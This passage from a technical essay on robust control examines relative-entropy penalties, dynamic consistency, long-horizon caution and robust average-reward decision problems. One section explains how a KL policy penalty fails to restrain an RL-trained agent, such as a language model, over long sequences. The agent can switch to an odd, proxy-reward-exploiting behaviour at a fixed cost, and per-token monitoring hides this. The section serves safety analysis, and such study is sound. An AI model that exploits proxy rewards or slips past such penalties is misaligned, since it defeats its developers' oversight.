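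The drawback is that the adversary can choose the worst error afresh at every step. Epstein and Schneider describe an "ambiguous random walk", in which a quantity moves up or down by one and the chance of a rise lies in a fixed interval, say 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose a bet pays 1 if the next two moves go in opposite directions. If the chance of a rise is unknown but constant, the bet wins with probability at least 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. With the rectangular set, the adversary can make the chance of a rise 0.6 after a rise and 0.4 after a fall, which lowers the bet's worst-case value to 0.40. The worst-case value of a bet on two moves in the same direction drops from 0.50 to 0.40.

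This caution is reasonable if the agent thinks the chance of a rise may shift with circumstances, because the adversary's strategy is then a real danger. It is excessive if the agent is sure that the chance is constant, because the rectangular set then makes the agent guard against a pattern it has already ruled out, and more steps give the adversary more such patterns to choose from.

### The chain rule for relative entropy

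A relative-entropy penalty avoids the inconsistency in a different way. Suppose that the agent observes $s_1$ and then $s_2$. The probability of the pair is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, and averaging under the alternative model $p$ gives the *chain rule*:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{s_1} p(s_1) \ln\frac{p(s_1)}{q(s_1)} + \sum_{s_1} p(s_1)\, D\big(p(\cdot \mid s_1) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid s_1)\big).$$

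The total is the relative entropy of the first step plus the average relative entropy of the later steps. The average uses the adversary's probabilities $p(s_1)$, not those of the reference model.

At a price of θ per unit, the adversary's bill therefore splits into one bill for each step. If later penalties are discounted in the same way as later rewards, the value of a state is

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_p \big\{ E_p[V(s')] + \theta D(p \,\|\, q) \big\} \Big\},$$

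where $q$ is the reference distribution of the next state $s'$ after action $a$. The inner minimum is the one-step problem solved earlier, with $V(s')$ as the payoff, which gives

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) - \gamma\theta \ln E_q\big[e^{-V(s')/\theta}\big] \Big\}.$$

The adversary faces the same penalty per unit of relative entropy in every state, whatever it did before, so the agent needs to know only the current state to continue its plan. *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?* (Hansen and Sargent, 2001) uses the same recursion but writes the product γθ as a single θ.

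### Why a budget needs a memory

If the adversary has a fixed budget of relative entropy for the whole future, the amount available in one branch depends on how much it reserves for the others. Return to the investor who buys an amount $x$ at a cost of $x^2/2$, where each unit has a normally distributed return with variance 1. A coin that the investor knows to be fair now decides which asset is on offer. After heads the mean return is 1, and after tails it is either 1 or 2, which the investor knows in advance. The adversary can lower the mean returns but can't alter the coin. The table gives the planned purchase after heads, calculated for this example:

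| Mean return on offer after tails | Price θ = 1 | Budget of 0.125 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

When the asset after tails is better, the investor plans to buy more of it, so the adversary can do more harm there. The adversary therefore assigns a relative entropy of 0.20 to tails and only 0.05 to heads, which averages 0.125. Because the adversary can do less harm after heads, the investor plans to buy more there than the 0.50 it would buy against a fresh budget of 0.125. To carry out this plan, the investor must remember after heads that the adversary has only 0.05 left.

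Hansen and Sargent therefore add the remaining budget η to the state, so that the value becomes $V(s,\eta)$. At each step the adversary divides the budget between distorting the next observation and leaving amounts η′ for the states that may follow:

$$\eta = D(p \,\|\, q) + \gamma\, E_p[\eta'(s')].$$

The adversary divides its budget among the branches so that a little more would do equal harm in each. Otherwise it could do more harm by moving some of the budget from one branch to another. This common marginal harm is the penalty parameter θ. Hansen and colleagues point out that the extra state variable is redundant once θ is known. But the θ that corresponds to a given budget changes with the problem. In the example, θ is 1 when the two assets are alike and 2.16 when the asset after tails is better.

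### Is the inconsistency a defect?

Epstein and Schneider object to preferences with a budget because they let choices depend on events that didn't happen. They imagine two consumers who reach the same situation with equal wealth and face the same prices from then on, but who would have faced different prices if another event had occurred. The two can choose different spending plans even though they don't differ in habits or information. The investor who buys 0.50 or 0.68 after heads, depending on what tails would have offered, behaves in the same way.

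In a reply to an earlier version of this criticism, Hansen and Sargent argue that the inconsistency arises only if the adversary can choose again among all the original models after an observation. In the example, the adversary could then act as if it had reserved its whole budget for heads. The relative entropy after heads would be 0.25, and the investor would buy 0.29 instead of the planned 0.68. They see little appeal in letting the adversary revise the probabilities of events that have already occurred. If the agent carries the remaining budget forward, its original plan remains optimal and dynamic programming works.

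They compare the remaining budget with a consumer's habits, which also make present choices depend on the past. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because one can calculate habits from past consumption, whereas the remaining budget depends on what the agent planned to do in branches that never occurred. They also ask why an agent should commit to a separate budget for each step, as their critics prefer. Somebody would have to specify how that budget varies from state to state.

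Epstein and Schneider grant that the agent will carry out its chosen plan. But they argue that the theory must do more than explain one plan, because an ordinary Bayesian who believed the worst-case model would choose the same one. A theory of ambiguity has to be judged by what it implies across different problems, and there the agent's choices again depend on events that did not happen.

Hansen and Sargent are right that the inconsistency does no harm to someone computing a policy for a single problem. Their defence is weaker when the same relative-entropy budget must be used for several problems, and they doubt that a budget can be transferred from one environment to another. The dispute doesn't arise with a fixed penalty per unit of relative entropy, but the agent then gives up the simple maxmin guarantee over a stated set of models.

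### Why enlarging the set can fail

As an alternative, Epstein and Schneider suggest enlarging the entropy-constrained set until it is rectangular. They saw no unintuitive behaviour resulting from this, but couldn't rule it out. In *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent (2022) show that the enlarged set can be so large that it hardly restricts the adversary.

The problem arises because the chain rule weights the relative entropy after an event by the event's probability under the adversary's model. The adversary can therefore make an event almost impossible and enormously distort what follows it, while keeping the total relative entropy small. If the reference model gives the event a probability of 0.1, making it almost impossible takes a relative entropy of only $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$. At the start, the distortion seems to matter little because the event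 almost never happens under this model. But if the event happens, updating by Bayes' rule leaves only the distorted part. A rectangular set that contains this model must also contain one that combines the same distortion with the event's ordinary probability.

For a budget $\bar\eta$, the enlarged set places no limit on what follows an event whose reference probability is below $1 - e^{-\bar\eta}$. With the investor's budget of 0.125, this threshold is 11.8%. The table, calculated from Hansen and Sargent's formula, assumes that the adversary can also distort which branch occurs:

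| Reference probability of the branch | Highest relative entropy after it | Lowest mean return (reference: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | −0.13 |
| 0.12 | 3.87 | −1.78 |
| 0.10 | no limit | no limit |

With four equally likely branches, the investor already buys nothing in any of them. Most realistic problems have far more branches. In continuous time the result is more extreme, because the adversary can impose any distortion briefly enough that it adds almost no relative entropy. The enlarged set then contains every model, however implausible, that the reference model doesn't rule out over a finite period.

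Hansen and Sargent judge this by a test from the statistician Irving Good, who wrote in 1952 that a worst-case choice is reasonable only if the worst-case prior is reasonable too. Epstein and Schneider distinguish between the models that an agent considers possible and the larger set that represents its preferences, so not every model in the larger set has to be believable. The distinction makes the theory coherent, but it doesn't help an investor who refuses every asset because of models that nobody believes.

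The solution that Hansen and Sargent propose treats the two kinds of doubt differently. The agent starts with structured models, those it has substantive reasons to consider, and makes sure that they form a rectangular set. It guards against errors in all of them with a fixed price on relative entropy. In discrete time the rule becomes

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{q \in Q(s,a)} \Big( -\theta \ln E_q\big[e^{-V(s')/\theta}\big] \Big) \Big\},$$

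where $Q(s,a)$ contains the structured models' distributions for the next state. In their illustration, the structured models describe the growth of consumption, and two of their parameters can shift over time within a region around the estimates. To keep such a set rectangular, Hansen and Sargent limit how fast relative entropy can build up at each moment instead of limiting its total.

This rule is dynamically consistent and avoids the runaway enlargement. It suits an agent that believes the parameters may shift. If an agent believes that one of several fixed models is right throughout, its set of models usually isn't rectangular, and enlarging the set adds models that switch back and forth between the fixed ones, though the agent can give no reason for the switching.

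### Refusing free information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, think that problems like these discredit the whole approach. In their view, if Ellsberg's choices are rational, a person who makes them should not be embarrassed by what they imply over time. One implication is that the person may turn down free information.

Suppose the agent with the red, blue and green balls can decide whether to learn if the ball is green before it bets. Without this information, it bets on "blue or green", which is worth 2/3 of the prize. With the information, it foresees that it will switch to red, which reduces the value of its position to 1/2 as seen from the start. It would give up as much as a sixth of the prize to avoid learning this. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example, the agent knows nothing about the proportions of the two doubtful colours, and information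 reduces the value from two thirds of the prize to one third.

An agent that forces itself to keep its plans behaves oddly in a different way, by letting a sunk cost decide its bet. Suppose it can pay a fee in advance so that it also wins if the ball is green. When it learns that the ball isn't green, it bets on blue if it paid the fee and on red if it didn't, even though the fee no longer affects any payoff.

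Siniscalchi has the best reply to the charge about information. The agent wants to avoid its own later choice, and staying ignorant is a way of committing itself. If it could bind itself to bet on blue whatever it learned, the information would do it no harm. Information keeps its positive value under ambiguity, but here the agent has to give up commitment to get it. A controller that computes its whole policy in advance and then executes it already has this commitment. The reply explains why other agents refuse the information, but they still give up part of the prize to prevent their own later choice. Siniscalchi answers that someone who has thought about this conflict and still has the same preferences isn't irrational, even if Al-Najjar and Weinstein would be embarrassed to have them.

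Dynamically consistent agents have no such reason to refuse information. If the urn agent uses the enlarged rectangular set whether or not it receives the information, it bets on "red or green" and values its position at 1/2 in both cases. An agent with a fixed penalty weight θ may even want information that it can't use. For example, a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, two steps from now. With θ = 20 and γ = 0.9, the agent values the gamble at 3.26 if it learns the outcome only on payment, and at 3.58 if it learns it one step earlier. The value is higher with early information because the adversary's penalty for the same distortion is discounted less when the distortion comes a step earlier.

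## What happens to robust caution as the horizon grows

Over a longer horizon, errors in the model have more time to do harm, but the adversary can also spread its relative entropy over more steps. A robust agent can therefore become less cautious as its horizon grows, stay equally cautious, or refuse almost any risk. The outcome depends on how the problem limits or penalises the adversary's relative entropy and on how long the harm the agent guards against would last.

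### Harm that passes

Suppose each step of a project has an independent, normally distributed payoff with mean 0.04 and variance 1. The agent must accept or reject the project as a whole, and rejecting it yields zero. An agent that trusts this reference model accepts. If an adversary lowers the mean of one payoff by $w$, the relative entropy between the altered model and the reference model is $w^2/2$.

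If the adversary has a total budget η for all $T$ steps, it does the most harm by lowering every mean equally. Then $Tw^2/2 = \eta$, so

$$w = \sqrt{2\eta/T}.$$

For η = 0.5, the mean falls by 1 in a project of one step, by 0.1 in a project of 100 steps, and by 0.01 in one of 10,000. The total harm grows with the square root of $T$, but the expected payoff grows in proportion to $T$, so the agent accepts the project if it lasts more than 625 steps. Greater patience has the same effect as a longer project. If both the rewards and the budget are discounted, the shift in the mean is $\sqrt{2\eta(1-\gamma)}$, which vanishes as γ approaches 1.

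Now give the adversary a price θ instead of a budget, and discount the rewards but not the relative entropy. A reward $t$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^t$, so the adversary minimises

$$\sum_t \Big( -\gamma^t w_t + \theta\,\frac{w_t^2}{2} \Big), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w_t = \frac{\gamma^t}{\theta}.$$

With θ = 10 and γ = 0.99, the shift is 0.1 now, 0.037 a hundred steps ahead and 0.0007 five hundred steps ahead. Discounting reduces the adversary's gain from distorting distant rewards but not the penalty for doing so, so the agent plans to trust its model more at later steps. It accepts the project because the adversary reduces the average value of a step by only about 0.025.

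This plan has the same weakness as a budget, because restarting the calculation resets it. An agent that restarts after a hundred steps will again guard against a shift of 0.1, rather than the 0.037 it had planned for. To follow its original plan, it has to remember when the plan began.

If the relative entropy is discounted like the rewards, as in the recursion with a fixed penalty coefficient per step, the factor $\gamma^t$ cancels and the shift is $1/\theta$ at every step. At $\theta = 10$ this lowers the value of each step by $1/(2\theta) = 0.05$, after counting the adversary's penalty, so the agent rejects the project at every horizon.

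### Harm that lasts

A bad payoff in that project lowers the agent's reward only once. Suppose instead that each normal draw permanently raises or lowers the reward the agent gets at every later step. Lowering a draw by one unit then reduces total discounted reward by $1/(1-\gamma)$, so with the relative-entropy penalty weight fixed at θ, the adversary lowers the draw's mean by $1/(\theta(1-\gamma))$. At θ = 10, that is 2 standard deviations for γ = 0.95 and 10 standard deviations for γ = 0.99.

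Rare disasters show the effect more sharply. Let an action carry, once, a reference probability of $p = 0.0001$ of a loss of 1 per step for ever. The loss is worth $L = 1/(1-\gamma)$, and the robust cost of the action is

$$\theta \ln\big(1 - p + p\,e^{L/\theta}\big).$$

For θ = 10 this gives:

| γ | Lasting loss | Expected cost | Robust cost | Feared probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.0007 |
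| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 | 11.6 | 0.69 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 0.02 | 108 | 0.99998 |

The adversary can make the disaster certain for a penalty of $\theta\ln(1/p)$, or about 92, which is more than it would gain from a lasting loss of 20. The loss exceeds 92 once the discount factor γ passes about 0.989, and the robust cost is then close to the loss minus 92. At γ = 0.995, the agent would give up more than half the value of a permanent income of 1 per step to avoid a single one-in-ten-thousand risk of the disaster. If it faces that risk at every step, the robust cost at γ = 0.99 rises to about 40, against an expected cost of 1.

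A patient agent should care more about permanent losses, and the expected loss in the table rises tenfold. But the feared probability also rises, from less than one in a thousand to near certainty, although the agent has learnt nothing about the risk. The discount factor isn't evidence about how likely the disaster is, so it shouldn't determine the feared probability.

### Rescaling the price

The obvious fix is to raise θ in proportion to the stakes. If $\theta = 0.5/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at γ = 0.95 and 100 at γ = 0.995, then $L/\theta$ is always 2. At every discount factor, the feared probability is then 0.0007 and the robust cost is about 3.2 times the expected cost.

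Pascal Maenhout proposed a rescaling of this kind in 2004 for an investor who distrusts a model of stock returns. With a fixed θ, the investor's caution changes with wealth, because wealth changes how much utility is at stake. Maenhout made θ proportional to the investor's value function, so that rich and poor investors with the same doubts hold the same share of their wealth in stocks.

Rescaling θ to keep caution about permanent losses constant weakens caution about temporary ones. In the project with passing harm, the feared shift is $1/\theta$, so rescaling lowers it from 0.1 at γ = 0.95 to 0.01 at γ = 0.995. No single θ can hold both kinds of caution steady as γ changes, because only permanent losses grow with $1/(1-\gamma)$.

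Tying θ to the value function also makes caution depend on where the agent sets the zero of its reward scale. Adding 1 to the reward at every step doesn't change an ordinary agent's choices, but it changes the value function and hence θ. The standard utility functions fix the scale in Maenhout's problem, but nothing fixes it for a planner with an arbitrary reward. The rule fails if the planner's value is zero.

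### How much error could the data have missed?

Hansen and Sargent's suggestion of choosing θ by asking how easily data could expose the worst-case model offers a way to set the price without reference to γ. Suppose a statistician has $n$ past payoffs with variance 1 and must say whether their mean was the reference value or lower by $w$. With equal prior odds, the best test goes wrong with probability

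$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{w\sqrt{n}}{2}\right),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Economists call this the *detection error probability*. To calibrate θ, one fixes an acceptable error, say 10%, and picks the θ whose worst-case model the statistician would misjudge that often:

| Past observations | Chance of misjudging a shift of 0.1 | θ for a 10% error | Feared shift at that θ |
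|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.31 | 3.9 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 12.3 | 0.081 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000003 | 39 | 0.026 |

A shift of 0.1 has a relative entropy of only 0.005 per step, but the total over an unlimited future is infinite, so enough data would expose the error with near certainty. An agent with θ fixed at 10 keeps guarding against this shift however long its record becomes. A calibrated agent eventually stops, because the 10% rule limits the total relative entropy over the whole record to about 3.3, whatever the record's length. Calibration therefore makes the per-step penalty act much like a limit on total relative entropy, though the limit applies to past observations instead of the future.

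Calibration also produces the rescaling that the agent needs when the loss is lasting. At θ = 10 and γ = 0.99, the adversary raises the probability of disaster to 0.69. Records of four similar risks would be enough to distinguish that model from the reference model with an error of 0.5%. With a thousand such records and a permitted error of 10%, the adversary's probability of disaster can be at most about 0.0023. This corresponds to θ = 0.32$L$, which is 32 at γ = 0.99 and 64 at γ = 0.995. The robust cost is then about seven times the expected cost at any discount factor.

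For the same thousand observations, the right θ for the project with passing harm is 12.3. The right θ therefore depends on the problem as well as the amount of data, and an agent that uses the same value for every task will usually be too cautious in some tasks or too trusting in others.

An agent can't use detection errors to determine how much it should fear a change that hasn't happened yet. Past data contain no evidence of a model error that begins tomorrow, so a calculation based on those data limits such an error only if the world continues as before. An agent also can't compile a record of its own irreversible disasters, so it has to rely on what happened to others in comparable situations.

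### Long-run averages over a set of models

Someone who finds the discount factor arbitrary may prefer to maximise the average reward per step over an unlimited future. Under the maxmin rule with a rectangular set of models, this means looking for the policy with the highest worst-case average.

Wang, Velasquez and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the robust discounted value, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, approaches the robust average reward as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1. They assumed that, under every policy and model, the process ends up in a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023), in *Beyond discounted returns*, showed that this assumption isn't needed if the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. In that case, there is an optimal policy that is deterministic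 and *stationary* (its choice depends only on the current state), and it gives the same guarantee against an adversary that remembers the whole history. When the discount factor is above some threshold, every stationary deterministic policy that is optimal for the discounted reward is also optimal for the average reward, but the paper leaves open how to find that threshold.

With the average reward, the adversary may be able to approach the worst case but never reach it. In an example from Grand-Clément and colleagues, the process leaves a starting state with probability α per step. At most a share $1-\alpha$ of the exits leads to a reward of −1 for ever, and the rest lead to 0 for ever. If α is 0.01, the long-run average can be as low as −0.99, and this lower limit approaches −1 as α shrinks. At α = 0 the process never leaves and the average is 0, so the increasingly bad models converge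 to a harmless one.

With discounting, a worst model exists, but its exit probability falls as the agent becomes more patient, because the adversary can delay harm when the agent still gives weight to later losses. The exit probability is 9% at γ = 0.99 and 1% at γ = 0.9999, while the worst-case reward per step drops from −0.82 to −0.98. Good's test involves inspecting the worst-case model to judge whether the agent's fears are plausible, but nothing goes wrong in the limiting model here.

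### When the best policy needs a memory

The results are much weaker when the adversary's choices for different actions in the same state are linked. Grand-Clément and colleagues adapt a game called the Big Match, in which the adversary picks one number $p$ between 0 and 1 and keeps it throughout. At each step the agent either stops or continues. Stopping gives a permanent reward of 1 with probability $1-p$ and of 0 otherwise. Continuing gives a reward of 1 with probability $p$ for that step, and the agent then chooses again.

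A stationary agent that never stops gets nothing if $p$ is 0. One that stops with positive probability at each step eventually stops, so it gets nothing if $p$ is 1. Every stationary policy therefore has a worst-case average of 0. An agent that tosses a fair coin once to decide whether to stop immediately or continue forever gets $\tfrac12(1-p) + \tfrac12 p = \tfrac12$ whatever $p$ is.

For every discount factor γ below 1, the best policy in this game is stationary and stops with a small probability at each step. That probability shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. The policy's worst-case average is therefore 0 even at γ = 0.9999, so solving a discounted problem with a very high γ is not a safe substitute for solving the long-run problem. In another example with linked choices, the agent can guarantee any average below 1, but not 1 itself.

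Wang and Si (2025), in *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain*, examine when memory is worthless. They study the equation

$$u(s) + \alpha = \sup_{\phi}\,\inf_{p}\; E_{\phi,p}\big[r + u(s')\big],$$

where φ is the agent's possibly random choice of action, $p$ the adversary's choice of probabilities, α the average reward, and $u(s)$ the lasting advantage of starting in state $s$. If the equation has a solution, α is the best worst-case average against an adversary that can react to the history, and a stationary policy attains it or comes arbitrarily close.

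If the adversary has to commit to one model while the agent can remember, the agent can sometimes do better than α. Over an unlimited horizon it can learn the fixed model, and the time spent learning does not lower its long-run average reward. Wang and Si show that, in problems where both sides can always steer the process back, a stationary policy is optimal against such an adversary exactly when the equation gives the same α with the order of choice reversed. The rectangular set therefore makes learning look useless by assuming that the model can change at every step.

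### Optimal for every patient agent

Temporary losses do not affect average reward, so a stricter criterion, *Blackwell optimality*, requires a single policy to be optimal for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1. Such a policy always exists in an ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions.

A robust agent may have no policy that stays optimal for every discount factor γ close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and colleagues construct two actions whose sets of models have boundaries that cross infinitely often. As γ rises towards 1, the worst-case model moves along these boundaries, and the better action keeps alternating between the two. But the difference in reward per step becomes negligible. If the worst-case model is chosen independently for each state and action, there is a single policy that comes within any given margin of the optimal reward per step once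 γ is high enough. The policies with this property are exactly those that optimise average reward.

The endless switching occurs only with oddly shaped sets. If the set can be described with polynomials, exponentials and logarithms, the robust values of two policies can cross only finitely many times, so a Blackwell-optimal policy exists. This covers sets that cap relative entropy and those based on most other common distances. When the adversary's choices for different actions are linked, a Blackwell-optimal policy may not exist even if the set has flat sides and finitely many corners, because the best randomisation may keep changing with γ.

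### A small change in the entropy limit

A policy can have a well-defined long-run average and still lose an unlimited amount in total. Wang and Atia (2026), in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with three states and no choices for the agent:

- In state $x$ the reward is ½, and the reference model moves to $x$, $y$ or $z$ with probability ⅓ each.
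- In state $y$ the reward is −1, and the process returns to $x$.
- In state $z$ the reward is 0, and the process stays there for ever.

The adversary may change the probabilities in $x$ as long as their relative entropy from the reference model is at most $\ln(3/2) \approx 0.405$. This is just enough to rule out $z$, leaving $x$ and $y$ with probability ½ each. The average reward is then 0. Any other permitted model eventually leads to $z$ and also gives an average of 0, so the robust average reward is 0.

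The adversary can still raise the probability of $y$ to $½ + t$ while letting the process escape to $z$ with probability only $t^2$. Each visit to $x$ then loses $t$ on average, and there are about $1/t^2$ visits before the process escapes, so the total loss is about $1/t$, which the adversary can make arbitrarily large by making $t$ small. The agent loses about 49 over 10,000 steps if $t = 0.01$, and about 490 over a million steps if $t = 0.001$, so the total loss grows without bound as the horizon grows, even though the loss per step tends to zero.

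Lowering the limit by little more than 1%, from 0.405 to 0.40, changes the worst total loss from unbounded to bounded, because the adversary can no longer make an escape arbitrarily unlikely. Every visit to $x$ then leads to $z$ with a probability of at least 0.0007, and the worst total loss is about 32 at any horizon (both figures calculated for this example).

This matters to an agent that can leave the system for a safe alternative that loses 0.0005 of reward per step. It should stay if judged by long-run average reward, but leave if judged by the worst-case total over any horizon up to about 900,000 steps. Wang and Atia construct other problems in which the gap between the worst-case average over $N$ steps and its limit shrinks as slowly as $N^{-1/10}$, or more slowly. At the $N^{-1/10}$ rate, making the gap ten times smaller takes ten billion times as many steps.

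They trace the three-state failure to the robust Bellman equations having no solution. When the average reward may depend on the starting state, the adversary and the agent in these equations compare long-run averages first, and compare temporary gains and losses only among choices that tie. A finite solution gives the best worst-case averages and a stationary policy that attains them from every state. Such a solution always exists if the adversary's sets have flat sides and finitely many corners. It also exists if the sets are defined by limits on relative entropy, provided each limit is below $-\ln(1-p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability in the reference distribution for that limit.

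The limit is strict in practice. If a reference model contains a transition with a probability of 1%, the condition allows a relative entropy of only 0.01. Some larger sets still have solutions for other reasons, but a planner can't assume this. Even without a solution, every problem of this type with a closed set has an optimal stationary policy, and its worst-case average stays within any chosen tolerance of the optimum once the horizon is long enough. The lack of a solution affects the losses as the horizon grows and how the agent can calculate the policy.

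### A fixed price over an unlimited horizon

With a fixed price θ and no discounting, the model penalty leads to the long-run average

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\; -\frac{\theta}{n} \ln E_q\Big[e^{-(r_1 + \dots + r_n)/\theta}\Big],$$

which control theorists study as a long-run risk-sensitive criterion. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2024), in *Blackwell Optimality and Policy Stability for Long-Run Risk Sensitive Stochastic Control*, assume finitely many states and actions and enough *mixing*, meaning that the process forgets its starting point whatever the agent does. The criterion then has a single value for all starting states, and a stationary policy is optimal. If an agent that fully trusts its model has a unique best stationary policy, that policy also remains optimal for every sufficiently large θ, so a little distrust changes nothing.

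In these problems caution neither fades nor explodes as the horizon grows, but it still depends on how long harm lasts. Suppose the agent falls into a bad state with probability 0.0001 per step, loses 1 at each step it spends there, and recovers with a fixed probability per step. For θ = 10, the long-run losses are:

| Chance of recovery per step | Expected loss per step | Robust loss per step |
|---|---|---|
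| 0.20 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 |
| 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

If ρ is the chance of recovery, the adversary incurs a penalty of $-\theta\ln(1-\rho)$ per step for keeping the agent in the bad state, and gains 1 per step. This is worthwhile if ρ is below $1 - e^{-1/\theta}$, which is 9.5% here. Below that threshold, the adversary incurs a one-time penalty for causing the disaster, which vanishes in the average, and then prolongs the disaster indefinitely. Although mixing guarantees that a solution exists, the worst case the agent guards against can still be unreasonable.

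Bäuerle and colleagues also connect this criterion with its discounted version, whose optimal policies usually change over time. This happens because, as in the project with passing harm, the rewards are discounted and the relative entropy isn't, so the effective penalty coefficient $n$ steps ahead is $\theta/\gamma^n$. Bäuerle and colleagues prove that if the discount factor $\gamma$ is above a threshold that depends on $n$, the rule the discounted agent uses at step $n$ is optimal for the long-run problem when followed at every step. For any fixed $\gamma$, the rules for the distant future approach those of an agent that trusts its model completely, so someone who wants the cautious long-run policy should take the rule for an early step.

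### The policy penalty over long sequences

A policy penalty can weaken as the sequence gets longer, for much the same reason that the model penalty becomes excessive. Relative entropy adds up over steps, so the agent keeps incurring a penalty for a departure from the reference policy that stays surprising at every step. If the reference policy gives an action a probability of ½ each time, always taking that action adds a penalty of 0.69β per step. At β = 1, an extra proxy reward of 0.01 per step will never offset this, however long the sequence.

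But the reference policy may itself take up a behaviour once it has started. A language model that has written several lines of a poem expects more of the poem. Suppose the reference policy gives a probability of one in a million to switching, at the start, to some odd behaviour and keeping it up to the end. An agent that always switches has a relative entropy of 13.8, whether the sequence has a hundred steps or a million. If the behaviour earns an extra proxy reward of 0.01 per step, the optimal policy at β = 1 adopts it with these probabilities:

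| Steps | Extra proxy reward | Probability of the odd behaviour | Relative entropy per step if the agent always switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.000003 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| 1,400 | 14 | 0.55 | 0.010 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.998 | 0.007 |

The calculation is the same as for the irreversible loss, with an exploit in place of the disaster. In both cases the penalty is incurred once and is proportional to the logarithm of the event's rarity, while the consequence grows with the horizon. Over a long horizon, the model penalty therefore makes the agent too cautious, and the policy penalty stops restraining it.

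Raising β in proportion to sequence length keeps the exploit rare, but it has the same drawback as rescaling θ. A one-step improvement worth 5 multiplies the odds of the better choice by 148 at β = 1, but by only 1.6 at β = 10. A developer monitoring relative entropy per token would also see it fall as sequences get longer, even if the agent switched every time.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell made a more general case in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024). Their reference policy is a Bayesian imitator, which predicts what a trusted person would do by weighing many hypotheses about that person. In an unprecedented situation, which an agent can often create itself, the imitator has no evidence against the hypothesis that the person would now start behaving in some simple new way, so it still gives that behaviour a modest probability. They prove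 that an agent can then get close to the highest achievable reward, and that the relative entropy this requires depends on how complicated the situation and the reward are to describe, not on the length of the episode.

The theorem concerns an ideal imitator and an agent that can find the best policy. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with reinforcement learning and a policy penalty. They take the results as evidence that the problem is plausibly relevant in practice, but concede that the systems of the time were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. The argument is strongest where the reference policy continues whatever it has begun. A developer can measure this directly by starting an unwanted behaviour and recording how likely the reference policy is to continue it.

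A quantiliser that samples whole sequences gives better protection over long horizons, because its limit on the probability of the odd behaviour doesn't depend on the sequence's length. If each step of the behaviour does damage, the expected harm still grows, but only in proportion to the number of steps.

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference policy instead. Their cautious imitator gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible hypothesis about the trusted person. With the remaining probability, it asks that person for help. If one plausible hypothesis gives the odd behaviour a 1% chance at each step, the penalty for continuing it is at least 4.6β per step, so the total again grows with the length of the sequence. The drawback is that the agent often asks for help in new situations and avoids good actions that only some of the hypotheses predict.

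## Agents that learn while doubting their models

More data helps an agent choose among its models, but if all of them are wrong, the best-fitting one can still lead it to a losing action. Lanzani (2025) gives an example in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*. A coin lands heads with probability 0.6. In each round, an agent can bet one unit on heads or tails, or abstain, and it sees the toss whatever it does. It considers two models, in which heads has probability 0.9 or 0.4, and initially gives them equal weight.

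The agent therefore starts by expecting heads with probability 0.65. It bets on heads, which is the best choice and earns 0.2 per round on average. But the relative entropy of the true coin is 0.081 with respect to the 0.4 model and 0.311 with respect to the 0.9 model, so after a hundred tosses the evidence favours the 0.4 model by odds of roughly ten billion to one. Although the agent has applied Bayes' rule correctly, it then bets on tails in every round and loses 0.2 per round on average, when it could abstain and lose nothing.

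### Distrust that follows the evidence

A model penalty with a fixed θ doesn't solve this problem. An agent that has settled on the 0.4 model values a bet on tails at

$$-\theta \ln\big(0.6\,e^{-1/\theta} + 0.4\,e^{1/\theta}\big),$$

which is positive only if its distrust, $1/\theta$, is below $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$. With more distrust than that it abstains, which avoids the loss. But it also abstains if the coin really does land heads with probability 0.4, when tails would earn 0.2 per round. With less distrust it bets on tails in both cases.

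Lanzani therefore lets the distrust depend on how well the models have explained the past. Let $Q$ be the set of models and $N$ a wider set of alternatives, which for the coin contains every possible bias. After $t$ observations,

$$\frac{1}{\theta_t} = \frac{1}{c\,t}\,\ln \frac{\max_{p \in N}\, p(\text{data})}{\max_{q \in Q}\, q(\text{data})} .$$

The logarithm measures how much better the best alternative fits the data than the agent's best model does. Dividing by $t$ gives the average per observation, and $c$ sets how much misfit the agent tolerates. The agent updates the weights of its models by Bayes' rule, computes each action's robust value under each model, and averages these values. It applies one level of distrust to the whole set of models, because Bayes' rule already lowers the weight of any model that fits worse than the others.

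For the coin, the best alternative's bias approaches 0.6 and the average log-likelihood ratio approaches 0.0811, so distrust approaches $0.0811/c$. If $c$ is below 0.2, this exceeds 0.405 and the agent abstains. If the true bias is 0.4, the total log-likelihood ratio stays near ½ on average however many tosses there are, so distrust falls towards zero. With $c = 0.1$, distrust typically drops below 0.405 after about a dozen tosses, and the agent then takes the profitable bet.

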